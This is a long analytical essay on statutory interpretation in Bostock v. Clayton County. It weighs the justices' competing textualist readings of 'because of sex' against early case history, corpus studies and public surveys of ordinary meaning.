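Gorsuch's best question was how specifically to describe an application of the statute. Few people in 1964 would have expected it to protect a gay man from dismissal. Many more would have expected it to protect a man whose employer fired him for something it accepted in women. Both descriptions fit Gerald Bostock, and a court cannot choose between them by asking what people expected in 1964. It faces much the same choice when it picks a comparator, because it must decide whether to describe him as attracted to men or to his own sex. Asking what people expected therefore leaves open the question it was supposed to answer.

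Gorsuch also doubted that judges would apply the argument evenly. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids any "public entity" to discriminate against a qualified person because of a disability. In *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998), Pennsylvania argued that Congress had not envisioned applying the act to prisoners. The Court held that whether Congress had anticipated a particular application of an unambiguous text was "irrelevant". Gorsuch observed that nobody had raised similar doubts about applying the act to post offices. Protection for an unpopular group will often look unexpected because the group was unpopular, so a rule against unexpected applications favors people who already had the public's sympathy.

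That is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it does not quite answer Alito. A state prison is a public entity on any understanding of the words, so Pennsylvania was asking for an exception. Alito denied that he wanted an exception and said that he was using the norms of 1964 to understand the text. He distinguished *Oncale*, the male harassment case, in the same way.

### Applications that people once disputed

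The majority's examples from the early years of Title VII weaken Alito's argument more. In 1965 the EEOC officially took the position that listing men's jobs and women's jobs separately helped applicants and was not discriminatory, but it reversed itself by the end of the decade. In 1974 a trial court held that the statute did not stop an employer from firing an employee who refused his sexual advances, and courts began to recognize such claims only in the later 1970s. Lower courts had also found no sex discrimination in Martin Marietta's refusal to hire the mothers of young children. One early EEOC commissioner complained that the sex provision was "difficult to . . . control".

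Gorsuch used this history to argue that limiting the statute to expected applications would overturn much settled law. The history also bears on what the words meant. Alito described discrimination because of sex as a familiar and well-understood concept in 1964. Yet a year later, the agency enforcing the law did not think it prohibited advertising a job for men. Perhaps the concept was less settled than the old state constitutions suggest. Or perhaps officials understood the words but failed to see what they required, in which case Alito's average Americans could have made the same mistake.

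The employers made a related argument from the canon that Congress does not hide elephants in mouseholes, which means courts presume that Congress does not make fundamental changes through vague or minor provisions. Gorsuch admitted that protecting gay and transgender employees was an elephant, but he saw no mousehole, because the ban on sex discrimination is a major provision written in "starkly broad terms".

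### Kavanaugh's objection and *Brown*

Kavanaugh complained that the majority had answered an argument he was not making by "confusing ordinary meaning with subjective intentions". He wrote that no one disagrees that judges should follow the text rather than legislators' subjective intentions. He accepted that the statute reaches cases its supporters never intended, such as discrimination against men, but only where English speakers would recognize them as sex discrimination.

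Kavanaugh developed the point in a footnote about *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in public schools. A group of scholars had suggested in a brief that *Brown* supported the employees' way of reading Title VII. Kavanaugh divided *Brown* into two questions. The first was what "equal protection" means, and he answered that it gives each person a right against racial discrimination by the state. The second was whether that principle applies to public schools, which did not exist in any comparable form when the Fourteenth Amendment took effect in 1868. He compared answering the second question to applying the First Amendment to the internet. *Bostock* would have resembled that part of *Brown* if it had concerned a kind of employer unknown in 1964, such as a social media company, but it concerned the meaning of the prohibition itself.

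The footnote explains when an unexpected application is harmless, but not how to identify the principle being applied. Many Americans in 1868 accepted racial segregation, and many would have said that "equal protection" did not forbid separate schools. To call *Brown* correct "as a matter of original public meaning", as Kavanaugh does, he has to state the meaning of 1868 in general terms and set aside much of what people then thought it required. Gorsuch treats Title VII the same way. Kavanaugh could answer that segregation laws openly sorted people by race, whereas an employer can fire gay men and lesbians alike without mentioning sex. That is a serious answer, but it depends on how one describes the employer's rule, not on what anyone expected in 1964.

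### Thirty judges out of thirty

The dissenters argued that if the words had the meaning Gorsuch gave them, someone would have noticed earlier. Kavanaugh wrote more than once that "30 out of 30" appellate judges in the first ten circuits to rule on the question had found that Title VII did not cover sexual orientation discrimination. Alito added that when Congress rewrote parts of Title VII in 1991, it overturned numerous court decisions it disliked but left the existing decisions on sexual orientation in place, although it had two bills before it to add sexual orientation to the statute.

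Those earlier judges did look at the text. In *Living Textualism* (2021), the law professor Cary Franklin collects opinions from the 1970s and 1980s that relied on the "plain meaning" of "sex", some of which quoted a dictionary. In *Ulane v. Eastern Airlines* (1984), for example, the Seventh Circuit held that the ban on sex discrimination plainly forbids discriminating against women because they are women and against men because they are men. Franklin cites these opinions against Grove's suggestion that gay and transgender employees might have won decades earlier if courts had been textualist. She thinks the employees would almost always have lost anyway.

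The count is weaker evidence than it appears. Alito himself describes two of the ten decisions as endorsing the employers' reading only in passing, and one of those two was *Ulane*, which concerned a transgender pilot. The earliest of the ten came in 1979, 15 years after the statute. The 30 judges did not each consider the question afresh, because judges follow earlier rulings. They were also unanimous only about sexual orientation. Franklin notes that in 1977 an appellate judge relied on the statute's language in dissenting in favor of a transgender employee, and that the trial judge in *Ulane* had ruled for the pilot while "working with the word that the Congress gave us".

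Prejudice may also have affected how judges read the words. The appeals court in *Ulane* doubted that "a woman can be so easily created from what remains of a man". In 1986 the Supreme Court called a gay man's claim to constitutional protection "facetious". Franklin argues that no interpretive method would have helped gay and transgender people while judges saw them this way.

Relying on early rulings raises another problem for the dissenters. Kavanaugh thought the Court had "rightly concluded" that sexual harassment is discrimination because of sex, as a matter of ordinary meaning. Some judges in the 1970s had thought otherwise, so on his view judges can misread the ordinary meaning of this phrase. He could reply that courts corrected the mistake about harassment within a few years, but rejected gay employees' claims for almost four decades. Longer agreement is better evidence, though not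 by much if the later judges were mostly following the earlier ones.

### Hively and the open case for updating

The agreement ended in April 2017, when the full Seventh Circuit ruled 8 to 3 for Kimberly Hively. She was a lesbian who taught part-time at Ivy Tech Community College in South Bend, Indiana, and had unsuccessfully applied for at least six full-time jobs there. A three-judge panel had rejected her suit the year before because precedent required it to, but had urged the full court to reconsider.

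Chief Judge Diane Wood held that discrimination because of sexual orientation is a form of sex discrimination. ABA Journal's *Title VII protects gay workers, 7th Circuit rules* quotes her remark that it was "neither here nor there" whether Congress had understood the full scope of its words. The remark resembles Gorsuch's reasoning, but Wood did not claim to be recovering the statute's 1964 meaning. Franklin points out that Wood asked what the correct rule was now, in light of the Supreme Court's later decisions. Wood also thought it bizarre that a person could marry on Saturday and lose a job for it on Monday.

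Judge Richard Posner, who joined the majority in *Hively*, wrote that Title VII "invites an interpretation that will update it to the present", in a passage quoted in Simple Justice's *Seventh Circuit’s Hively Splits The Circuits (Update)* (2017). He called this "judicial interpretive updating", which he said presupposes a long interval between a statute's enactment and its reinterpretation. He would have preferred his colleagues to admit that they were giving the statute a meaning that the Congress of 1964 "would not have accepted". Alito quoted this in *Bostock* and told the majority to admit that it was doing the same.

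Judge Diane Sykes, in dissent, agreed with Posner about 1964 but drew the opposite conclusion. Ohio Employer Law Blog (2017) quotes her view that the change in attitudes toward gay people "informs a case for legislative change". She wrote that the only question for a court was whether the prevailing interpretation was wrong "as an original matter". A textualist has to side with Sykes on this, because textualism gives judges no power to update a statute. But Posner's admission does not show that Gorsuch was secretly updating the statute too, and Gorsuch could consistently reject both Posner's method and Sykes's history.

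Easterbrook, who holds that words have meaning only through shared understandings, also joined Wood's opinion. Evidently a judge can accept that account of language and still vote for the employee, although Alito later relied on it to explain why the employees should lose.

### The "traditional concept" of sex discrimination

Courts that ruled against gay and transgender employees often said Congress had in mind only the "traditional concept of sex". Franklin questioned that tradition in a 2012 article, *Inventing the "Traditional Concept" of Sex Discrimination*, which Gorsuch cited for the early history of the EEOC. According to the excerpt in Legal History Blog (2012), she described the courts' concept as an "invented tradition", the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for practices that are presented as old but are quite recent. Hobsbawm thought people invent such traditions to give a change,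 or resistance to a change, the authority of precedent.

Alito's list of old laws partly answers this, because it shows that legislatures had prohibited discrimination on account of sex since the nineteenth century, so courts did not invent the idea of equal treatment for men and women in the 1970s. But the list does not show that anyone had worked out the limits of that idea. The disputes about job advertisements, mothers and harassment suggest that nobody had, and that courts were setting the limits as they went while describing them as traditional.

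In *Living Textualism*, Franklin extends this argument to ordinary public meaning itself, which she thinks judges produce rather than find. They do so through choices that look methodological, such as which dictionary to use, whether to call a text ambiguous, and how heavily to weigh expected applications. She calls these choices shadow decision points and argues that judges rarely acknowledge them, though they often determine the result. She regards all three *Bostock* opinions as products of 2020 rather than 1964. The Court found protection for gay employees in the statute only after its same-sex marriage decisions, and the EEOC had reached that position in 2015, the year of the most important of those decisions. Eskridge and Nourse (2021) similarly charge that textualists, in *Bostock* and elsewhere, cherry-pick both text and context without a legal justification for their choices.

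Textualists can reply that social change removed a prejudice that had kept judges from seeing what the statute meant all along. Franklin considers this their best reply but thinks it forces them to concede too much, because they must admit that what judges perceive as the ordinary meaning shifts with society. The reply seems stronger than she allows, since people can take decades to notice what follows from a rule they have always accepted, and how they notice it does not affect whether it follows. But she is right that the reply weakens the case for textualism. If competent judges with dictionaries missed the meaning for 40 years, it is hard to maintain that textualism makes meaning easy to find or keeps a judge's values out of the search.

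### Using context without expectations

Alito was right that context can help establish what a text means without creating exceptions to it. One test is whether the context yields a meaning that a judge could state and then apply to other cases. The context in *New Prime*, the case about "contracts of employment", passes this test because the Court could establish the older usage without asking whether anyone had foreseen the dispute.

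The old laws against sex discrimination are evidence of the same kind, because they show how people used the phrase. Alito concluded from them that it meant "equal treatment for men and women". That is a good definition, but it does not decide the case, because it does not specify which woman a court should compare with Bostock. Gorsuch could accept it and still rule for Bostock.

Alito needed the sodomy laws, the psychiatric manual and the purge of Florida's teachers to get from the definition to his result. This evidence shows that readers in 1964 would have been appalled by the Court's application of Title VII, but it doesn't show how people used the words "discriminate" or "sex". This part of his argument is therefore very hard to distinguish from an appeal to expectations.

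Alito can respond that listeners routinely use their expectations to work out what a speaker means. When a host tells guests to help themselves to anything in the kitchen, they know from what hosts usually want that the offer doesn't include the toaster. A reader in 1964 might similarly have reasoned that Congress could not mean to protect people whom its own laws treated as criminals, and so must have used the phrase in some narrower sense. That would be a legitimate inference about meaning. But the guests can say what the narrower sense is, namely food and drink, and apply it to everything else in the kitchen. Alito's readers would have needed a restriction that excludes gay employees and still covers mothers and men harassed by other men. The inference is also riskier with statutes than with invitations, because Congress wanted to change employers' habits, whereas hosts seldom want to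 change those of their guests.

Social context can also support the broader reading. Eidelson argues that an ordinary reader who considers how legislatures typically communicate would reach the result in *Bostock*. *Faces of Formalism* (2026), a law review article on textualism and originalism, says that people who accept these methods disagree about how much weight to give the applications expected when a law was adopted. According to *Faces of Formalism*, their answer depends on whether they care more about fidelity to the original source of law or about having a predictable method. Textualists can therefore agree to follow the statute's 1964 meaning and still disagree about how much the expectations of 1964 should count.

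Alito claimed that if the whole American public had been surveyed in 1964, hardly anyone would have equated sex discrimination with discrimination against gay people. He was probably right, but Gorsuch agreed that the two concepts are distinct. Some of the same people might have said yes if the survey had also asked whether an employer who fires a man for dating men, but keeps a woman who dates men, has treated him worse because of his sex.

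## Surveys and text databases on the meaning of "because of sex"

Nobody polled Americans in 1964 about what Title VII covered, so Alito could only imagine what they would have said. In a case argued a few months after *Bostock*, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle a statute's natural meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (Grove 2022) quotes his remark and argues against the idea. By then, several scholars had tried something close to such a poll.

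If ordinary public meaning is a fact about how people understand words, researchers can search a corpus, a large database of texts, to see how people used the words when the statute was passed. They can also describe a firing to people today and ask whether the statute's words apply to it. The corpus study that Alito cited favored the employers, while the surveys favored the employees by modest margins. The results differ partly because the two methods measure different things.

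### What the database of the period contains

Phillips used the Corpus of Historical American English, which holds about 24 million words from each of the 1950s and 1960s, taken from magazines, newspapers, fiction and non-fiction. He searched for forms of the verb "discriminate" and excluded those followed by punctuation. "Against" followed the verb in 125 of the remaining 236 cases (53 percent), about five times as often as the second most common word. He took this as a sign that "discriminate against" had become a unit with its own meaning.

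He then found that the five words most often appearing near "discriminate against" were "Negro" or "Negroes", "Jews", "group", "women" and "because". He also found that "discrimination" followed "prejudice and" twice as often as any other word did. He cited these counts and dictionaries to support his view that the statute forbids only prejudiced treatment.

The counts don't show that the phrase had an extra meaning. Words can often appear together for grammatical reasons, as "on" follows "depend" because English calls for a preposition there. Phillips also counted a pair of words, though his claim was about the longer phrase "discriminate against ... because of" some trait. The neighboring words show whom Americans of the period usually described as victims of discrimination. Men are not among them, yet both dissents accept that Title VII protects men.

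The pairing with "prejudice" also has a simpler explanation. Prejudice is an attitude, and discrimination is conduct that often results from it. People pair words for this reason in "crime and punishment", though punishment is not part of what "crime" means. Phillips instead compared the pairing to legal doublets such as "cease and desist", whose halves mean nearly the same thing. But one of the dictionaries Phillips cited, from 1961, defines "discriminate" as treating people differently "on a class or categorical basis in disregard of individual merit", which an employer can do without any ill will.

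The study drew criticism before the Court ruled. Nees (2020), in *A New Textualist Argument in the Title VII Cases*, treated it as a late attempt to recast the textual evidence and warned about the risks of corpus linguistics. National Review, which had publicized the study, reported the charge that Phillips had "effectively incorporate[d] purpose into the very meaning of the words" and defended him by citing a passage in which Scalia denied that textualism rules out considering a text's purpose. That is a fair defense of considering purpose, but if the study's conclusion rests on purpose, the word counts don't support it.

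More generally, corpora contain published writing, which is a tiny part of what people said and wrote in any period. Grove also cites research arguing that the database Phillips used reflects a structural gender bias, which is a problem for a tool used to study sex discrimination. In *Legal Corpus Linguistics and the Half Empirical Attitude*, Bernstein (2021) argues that how often writers used a phrase in a certain way is an empirical finding, but the claim that judges should therefore read a statute that way is normative. She says users of the method tend to present both as empirical.

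In *The Meaning of Sex*, Eskridge, Slocum and Gries (2021) applied corpus methods to the word "sex", which the justices barely discussed. They argue that the opinions never defined the word properly, and that in the 1960s it covered more than the biological distinction the Court assumed. They also distinguish changes in language from changes in society. For example, a change in how society treats gay people can bring new cases under a statute even if the meaning of its words hasn't changed.

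A reply, *Textualism, Dynamism, and the Meaning of Sex*, argues that textualists never denied this last point and that the corpus analysis of "sex" is irrelevant to *Bostock*. The reply is right about relevance as the case was argued, because the employees had conceded the narrow definition and the justices disagreed about the rest of the phrase. Without the concession, though, the corpus work might have mattered a great deal. If "sex" in 1964 included some of what people now call gender or sexuality, a court could rule that the county fired Bostock because of sex without first finding the right comparator for him.

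### Vehicles again

*Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia 2020) used the word "vehicle", from Kavanaugh's park example, to test the tools judges rely on. In eight experiments with 1,327 participants, some people simply judged whether various things were vehicles, while others applied a dictionary definition or data from a modern corpus.

The three approaches gave systematically different answers. People who used dictionary definitions tended to read the word broadly, because a definition has to fit every case. People who used corpus data read it narrowly, focusing on typical examples such as cars. People who relied on their own sense of the word did not reliably agree with either group. Legal training made little difference. The results for 230 students at elite law schools and 98 American judges closely resembled those for the 999 laypeople.

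Tobia studied current English, so he could check dictionaries and corpora against living speakers, but nobody can do that for the English of 1964. Still, the pattern he found fits *Bostock* closely. Gorsuch based his reading on dictionary definitions and got a broad rule, while Phillips based his on a corpus and got a narrow one. Either result could be partly due to the tool.

The main fallacy Tobia identified is assuming that a use missing from a corpus falls outside the word's ordinary meaning. People write about what is common or interesting to them. A corpus from the 1950s would contain few sentences about employers discriminating against men or gay people, but their scarcity would not show that the words exclude either kind of discrimination. Experts can disagree even about common cases. A guest post at The Volokh Conspiracy on historical uses of "vehicle" notes that Scalia and Eskridge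 reached opposite conclusions about bicycles, and it presents corpus data as one kind of evidence without claiming to solve the "no vehicles in the park" puzzle.

In *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, Gries (2026) reviews the problems with the idea of ordinary meaning and recommends a corpus method based on prototypes. The method uses embeddings, which are numbers that software calculates to represent words, based on the contexts in which they appear. Gries argues that it is quick and easy to replicate, more so than asking a large language model, and that it can handle words that did not exist when the corpus texts were written. It could help a judge decide how close an electric scooter is to a typical vehicle, but it seems less suited to *Bostock*, because Title VII also covers people who are far from the typical victim of sex discrimination, such as the man in *Oncale*.

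### What people mean by "because of"

Gorsuch relied on precedent for the claim that "because of" ordinarily means but-for causation. Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, had already tested that claim in a nationally representative survey of almost 1,500 people eligible for jury service. Each participant read a short story modeled on a case in which the Court had adopted the but-for test. In the story based on *Gross*, an age discrimination case, an employer had two possible reasons for firing a worker, one of which was age.

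Macleod wrote four versions of each story and assigned them at random. The versions differed in whether age was necessary for the firing, meaning that the worker would have kept the job if not for age, and whether it was sufficient, meaning that it would have led to the firing on its own. They covered all four combinations, so he could see which property affected people's answers.

According to Marcia McCormick's review of the study for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, a sizable majority said the employer had fired the worker "because of" age even when age was not a but-for cause, and even when it was not sufficient either. Whether age was sufficient affected the answers much more than whether it was necessary. Most participants seemed to understand the phrase to require a substantial factor, a standard the Court had rejected. The minority were as confident as the majority that their reading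 was the only correct one.

These findings undermine one of Gorsuch's premises, though it is harder to tell whether they support Bostock's claim. On Gorsuch's account, Bostock's sex was necessary for his firing but not sufficient, since the county did not fire every man. People in Macleod's study gave less weight to necessity than the Court does, so they might be less likely to say that Bostock was fired because of his sex. But they also found causation in cases that fail the but-for test. A federal appeals court discussed the study in *United States v. Johnson* in 2024, according to Macleod's CV at Columbia Law School (2025).

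### Asking people to apply the statute

Macleod (2021) then tested the disputed words directly in *Finding Original Public Meaning*, which reports four studies on a nationally representative sample. Macleod ran all four before the Supreme Court ruled, so the decision could not influence the answers. Participants read about a firing and said whether the employer had fired the worker "because of" the worker's "sex". The employee was gay in one study, transgender in another, and in a third did not fit gender stereotypes, like the woman in *Price Waterhouse*. The last study returned to sexual orientation but reversed the moral slant of the story, to check whether people were stretching the words to blame an employer they disliked.

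Berman and Krishnamurthi report that, for the gay employee, 47 percent of respondents answered "clearly yes", 13 percent "probably yes", 17 percent "probably no" and 23 percent "clearly no". In *Because of Sex*, an earlier summary of the project, Macleod reports that most people answered yes even when they had to use a narrow definition of "sex" from the 1960s. Agreement was stronger under the "motivating factor" wording and for transgender employees than for gay ones.

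Macleod concluded that the majority was "probably right" about how an ordinary reader in 1964 would have understood the statute. Berman and Krishnamurthi think the numbers fit at least as well with the conclusion that the phrase has no ordinary meaning on this point. Macleod can partly answer them, because respondents found sexual orientation claims at least as clearly covered as the gender-stereotype claims that courts have accepted for decades. If 60 percent is too low to support the result in *Bostock*, it may also be too low to support the gender-stereotype claims. Berman and Krishnamurthi could accept that result, since they warn against assuming that *Price Waterhouse* was correct on textualist grounds.

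Whatever the right threshold is, the survey fits poorly with the justices' certainty. Gorsuch wrote that "no ambiguity exists" about how the statute applied to these employees, but four in ten respondents disagreed with him. Kavanaugh acknowledged that ordinary meaning can be hard to assess but added, "Not here." Only a minority of Macleod's respondents shared his reading, and twice as many chose "clearly yes" as "clearly no".

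Tobia and Mikhail (2021), in *Two Types of Empirical Textualism*, found a more even split. In their story, an employer tells a man named Mike that he is losing his job because "I just don't think that having gay employees is good for business." When asked whether the employer fired Mike because of his sex, 53 percent of respondents said yes and 47 percent said no, which Berman and Krishnamurthi call a statistical tie.

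Tobia and Mikhail also asked their respondents other questions, and Berman and Krishnamurthi use the answers to challenge the whole study. Some respondents had only to say whether the employer fired Mike because of his sexual orientation. The story makes it obvious that it did, but about one in six said no. Others had to say whether the employer would still have fired Mike if he had been a woman named Michelle, married to a man, with everything else unchanged. It plainly would not have, but 36 percent said it would. Berman and Krishnamurthi conclude that the respondents were careless and confused.

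Some respondents were surely guessing, but those who were paying attention must have disagreed too. Suppose everyone who got the obvious question wrong was guessing. Guessers are right half the time, so if one answer in six was wrong, about a third of the respondents were guessing. If a third of the people who judged whether the employer fired Mike because of his sex were also guessing, and their guesses split evenly, then about 54.5 percent of the attentive people said yes.

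The instruction to keep everything else the same may also have caused some of the mistakes about Michelle. Some people may have held constant the employer's belief that the worker is gay, even though Michelle has a husband. Alito wanted to hold the same belief constant. The survey cannot show how many people reasoned this way and how many misread the question.

Two other stories produced the strangest results. Most respondents said that an employer who fires a woman for being pregnant does not fire her because of her sex, and that an employer who fires someone for being in an interracial marriage does not do so because of that person's race. Both majorities were larger than the one in Mike's favor. Berman and Krishnamurthi know of no scholar or judge who predicted this pattern. The pregnancy result suggests that the Court may have followed public intuition when it ruled against pregnant employees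 in *General Electric v. Gilbert*. But even Alito accepted that Title VII protects employees in interracial relationships, and a judge who relied on this survey to interpret the statute would have to take that protection away.

### Similar questions, different answers

The pregnancy result shows that people don't apply "because of" the way Gorsuch did. In the stories other than Mike's, 26 to 34 percent of respondents wrongly answered the question corresponding to the one about Michelle, so about two-thirds or more saw that changing the worker's sex or race would have saved the job. Most respondents must have accepted that sex was a but-for cause of the pregnant woman's firing, yet most denied that she was fired because of her sex.

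Someone looking for the ordinary meaning of Title VII might ask three different questions. One is "Would you call this sex discrimination?", which is a question about usage because it asks for a label. People usually choose the most specific label they have. They call a figure with four equal sides and four right angles a "square", although it is also a rectangle. People who know the term "sexual orientation discrimination" will tend to prefer it for the same reason. Kavanaugh's evidence about statutes, human resources departments and advocacy groups answers this usage question, and the 1964 poll that Alito imagined probably would too.

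"Did the employer fire him because of his sex?" is an application question, which asks people whether the statute's words fit the facts. People can no longer choose a more specific label instead, but they still have to decide which sense of "because" applies. Berman and Krishnamurthi argue that when we give someone's reason for acting, we partly adopt that person's own view of it. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but someone can believe that Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Clemens did. In the same way, an employer might fire a man "because he's gay" without thinking that the reason has anything to do with his being a man. People may therefore answer no if they take the question to be about the employer's thinking, but yes if they take it to be about whether his sex made the difference.

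The question about Michelle contains none of the statute's words. Answering it requires a prediction, and Gorsuch needed a legal rule to conclude from that prediction that an employer had violated Title VII.

| Question | Opinion it matches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Would you call this sex discrimination? | Kavanaugh's, and Alito's imagined poll | Laws and institutions usually list the two kinds of discrimination separately |
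| Did the employer fire him because of his sex? | None of them exactly, though all three claim to answer it | Yes: 60 percent (Macleod), 53 percent (Tobia and Mikhail) |
| Would the employer have fired a woman married to a man? | Gorsuch's | No: 64 percent (Tobia and Mikhail) |

Tobia and Mikhail divide textualists along similar lines, into those who apply "ordinary criteria" and those who apply "legal criteria." Alito and Kavanaugh apply ordinary criteria, which equate a statute's ordinary meaning with how ordinary people understand it. Gorsuch applies legal criteria, which combine the common understanding of the words with their established legal meanings and whatever follows from those. This division explains how each side could be sincere, but the survey results don't match it neatly. The employees narrowly won by ordinary criteria, yet Alito and Kavanaugh voted against them. Gorsuch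 sided with the employees, the more popular answer, but used legal criteria, which ordinary people do not seem to use.

A survey that used Kavanaugh's shorthand, "discriminate because of sex", could get different answers from one that kept the possessive, as the statute does. Berman and Krishnamurthi point out that an employer who refuses to hire Casey for having committed sexual harassment might be acting "because of sex", in one sense of the word, but not "because of Casey's sex".

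Researchers cannot avoid these choices, and the justices disagreed about some of them. The question about Michelle gives her a husband, which makes her Gorsuch's comparator. Berman and Krishnamurthi think Michelle should be gay. If the researchers had given her a wife, nearly every attentive respondent would have said that the employer would fire her too, and the survey would have seemed to support Alito. Macleod recognizes the problem. He argues that textualists have to choose what question their ordinary reader is answering and what the reader may consider besides the text, and that they make both choices inconsistently and without noticing. Surveys do little to constrain a judge who can choose the question after seeing the answers.

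### Readers of 1964 and readers today

These surveys can test how people use words now but not how people used them when the civil rights bill was passed, which McCormick's review treats as a real limit on Macleod's method. Macleod tried to reduce the problem by giving respondents a definition of "sex" from the period. That controls for change in the meaning of one word, but it cannot give respondents the assumptions about homosexuality that Alito thought readers in 1964 brought to the whole sentence.

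Kavanaugh cannot easily object to using a survey from around 2020 as evidence of what the phrase meant in 1964, because he wrote that its meaning had not changed since then. Alito can object more consistently. Today's respondents grew up with decades of rulings on harassment and stereotyping, and some had probably heard that the EEOC already treated discrimination against gay employees as sex discrimination. This could make them read the phrase more broadly than readers in 1964 did. But people today also know "sexual orientation" as a standard entry in lists of protected traits, which gives them a reason to distinguish it from sex that few readers in 1964 had. The direction of the bias is therefore unknown, and with majorities of 53 and 60 percent, even a small bias could reverse the result.

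### How many readers, and which ones

Grove questions whether polls can test textualism at all. If a statute means what most people think it means, she asks, must the majority be 60 percent or 90? She also doubts that the general public is always the right audience. Her example is *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), in which Scalia wrote for the Court that an agency's power to "modify" a rule requiring telephone companies to file their rates did not allow it to exempt most of those companies. Researchers later put a version of the question to 534 people, and 52 percent sided with the dissent. But the statute's main readers were the agency and the companies, who knew much more about telephone regulation than a random sample of people.

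Title VII is a better candidate for a poll, because it governs ordinary workplaces and employees need to know what it protects. But Grove's deeper objection still applies. She argues that ordinary meaning, as prominent textualists use the term, is a legal concept. They look for what a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand, and they disagree about how much that reader knows. No survey can settle which reader a court ought to imagine. McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning*, find the same uncertainty among originalists, the scholars and judges who hold that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Originalists agree on looking for the original public meaning, but not on whether it is the meaning that laypeople or people with legal knowledge would find.

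This defense of textualism weakens the usual argument for it. Kavanaugh wanted courts to follow ordinary meaning so that citizens could learn the law by reading it, but that argument is much weaker if actual citizens read the statute differently from the reasonable reader. Berman and Krishnamurthi see a danger in the opposite approach, taking polls at face value. If the public's intuitions are as odd as the pregnancy and interracial marriage results suggest, then ordinary meaning is often odd too, and judges cannot find it by consulting their own sense of the language.

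Laypeople may not want judges to rely on lay intuitions. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse report that ordinary people also look to technical meanings when they interpret legal texts. The three scholars argue for a presumption that statutory terms carry their legal meanings, and they offer this as a new justification for *Bostock*. If readers in 1964 also assumed that a statute's words had their legal sense, that would support the weakest step in Gorsuch's argument, his move from public to legal meaning. If people today read statutes this way, the surveys would also be harder to interpret, because someone who says that Mike's employer did not fire him because of his sex may still believe that a court should give those words the meaning lawyers give them.

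## Whether textualism is one method or several

Each of the three justices who wrote opinions in *Bostock* wrote as if textualism were a single method that someone else had misapplied. Several scholars have since concluded that the justices were following different methods under the same name, although these scholars disagree about how many methods there are and how they differ.

If a justice misapplied a shared method, applying it more carefully would have led to the right answer, but if the methods differed, all three justices could have applied their own correctly and still disagreed.

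### Grove's two camps

Grove finds two methods in the opinions. Under formalistic textualism, which she attributes to Gorsuch, a judge parses the words together with their semantic context (the surrounding statutory language) and gives little weight to anything else. Under flexible textualism, which she attributes to the dissenters, a judge also starts from the text but may use social context and practical consequences to make sense of it.

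Grove prefers the formalistic version mainly because of its effect on judges, not because of a view about language. Presidents nominate justices through a political process, but under the Constitution justices are expected to decide cases by law. As *Faces of Formalism* summarizes her argument, each further source judges may consult gives them more leeway to read a political preference into a statute, perhaps without noticing. Committing in advance to a fairly rule-bound method leaves them less room to favor the political forces that put them on the bench, and gives the public more reason to accept their decisions. Grove would therefore have courts ignore social and policy context, allow only a closed set of presumptions based on values, and give up the rule against absurd results. She concedes that her method can seem wooden.

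*Bostock* gives this argument some support, because a conservative justice reached a result that many conservatives opposed. But one vote cannot show that the method produced the result, and Dorf's conjecture that Gorsuch also had some sympathy for the result would explain the vote equally well. A more serious problem is that formalistic textualism did not determine the result by itself. Gorsuch had to choose a comparator, and neither the words of Title VII nor the surrounding provisions specified which one to use. A judge who excludes social context to limit discretion may just exercise that discretion at a different step, where it is harder to see.

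In a Jotwell review of Grove's article, Anita Krishnakumar, a law professor who has studied which interpretive tools the justices cite in more than a thousand opinions, called the observation that textualism contains competing strands "long overdue" and thought *Bostock* an excellent case for exploring it. But her own article *Backdoor Purposivism*, quoted in *Faces of Formalism*, argues that the Court's textualists have been quietly reasoning from purpose. If she is right, some of what Grove calls flexible textualism may be a mix of textualism and purposivism rather than a second version of textualism.

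Kavanaugh does not fit neatly into Grove's division. He cared about context, but mostly about evidence of how people and legislatures use words. *Textualism's Defining Moment* points out that he, like Gorsuch, declined to rely on the hostility toward gay people in 1964, which was central to Alito's dissent. The dissenters agreed on the outcome and on reading the phrase as a whole, but disagreed about what a judge should consider.

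### The twelve choices

Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia think two categories are far too few. In *Textualism's Defining Moment*, they identify at least twelve kinds of choice that textualists have to make in hard cases and that textualist theory doesn't clearly resolve. The table shows how the first seven arose in *Bostock*.

| Choice | Gorsuch | Alito | Kavanaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text | The 1964 provision | The 1964 provision and the 1991 amendment | The 1964 provision |
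| Which date | 1964, with help from later rulings | 1964 | 1964 or later, since the meaning had not changed |
| Separate words or whole phrase | Separate words | Whole phrase | Whole phrase |
| Ordinary or technical meaning | Technical, for "because of" | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Which linguistic sources | Dictionaries and precedent | Dictionaries, old laws and a corpus study | Common speech and later laws |
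| Broad or narrow reading | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| Which context | Neighboring words and other statutes | The norms of 1964 | Other statutes and general usage |

The list also includes the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for unusually specific wording before accepting that Congress gave an agency a power of great economic or political significance. It also includes substantive canons, which are presumptions based on values rather than grammar, such as the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguities in penal laws in the defendant's favor. None of the *Bostock* opinions based its conclusion on the major questions doctrine or a substantive canon.

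Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia fault Kavanaugh for his choice of text, because he ignored the 1991 amendment to Title VII and its "motivating factor" test. Gorsuch could leave the amendment aside because he ruled for the employees anyway, but a dissenter who denied that Title VII protected them at all had to address both the original provision and the amendment.

The right date for fixing Title VII's meaning is less obvious than the justices assumed. Clayton County is a local government, and Title VII did not cover government employers until Congress amended it in 1972. By then, thousands of gay people had come out and were demanding equal treatment. Alito's preferred test of causation dates from 1991. Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia therefore do not see how 1964 could be the right year. But the other two employers were private companies, which makes 1964 a more natural date for them. A judge who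 followed this reasoning might have to give the same sentence one meaning for Bostock and another for Zarda, which no justice proposed.

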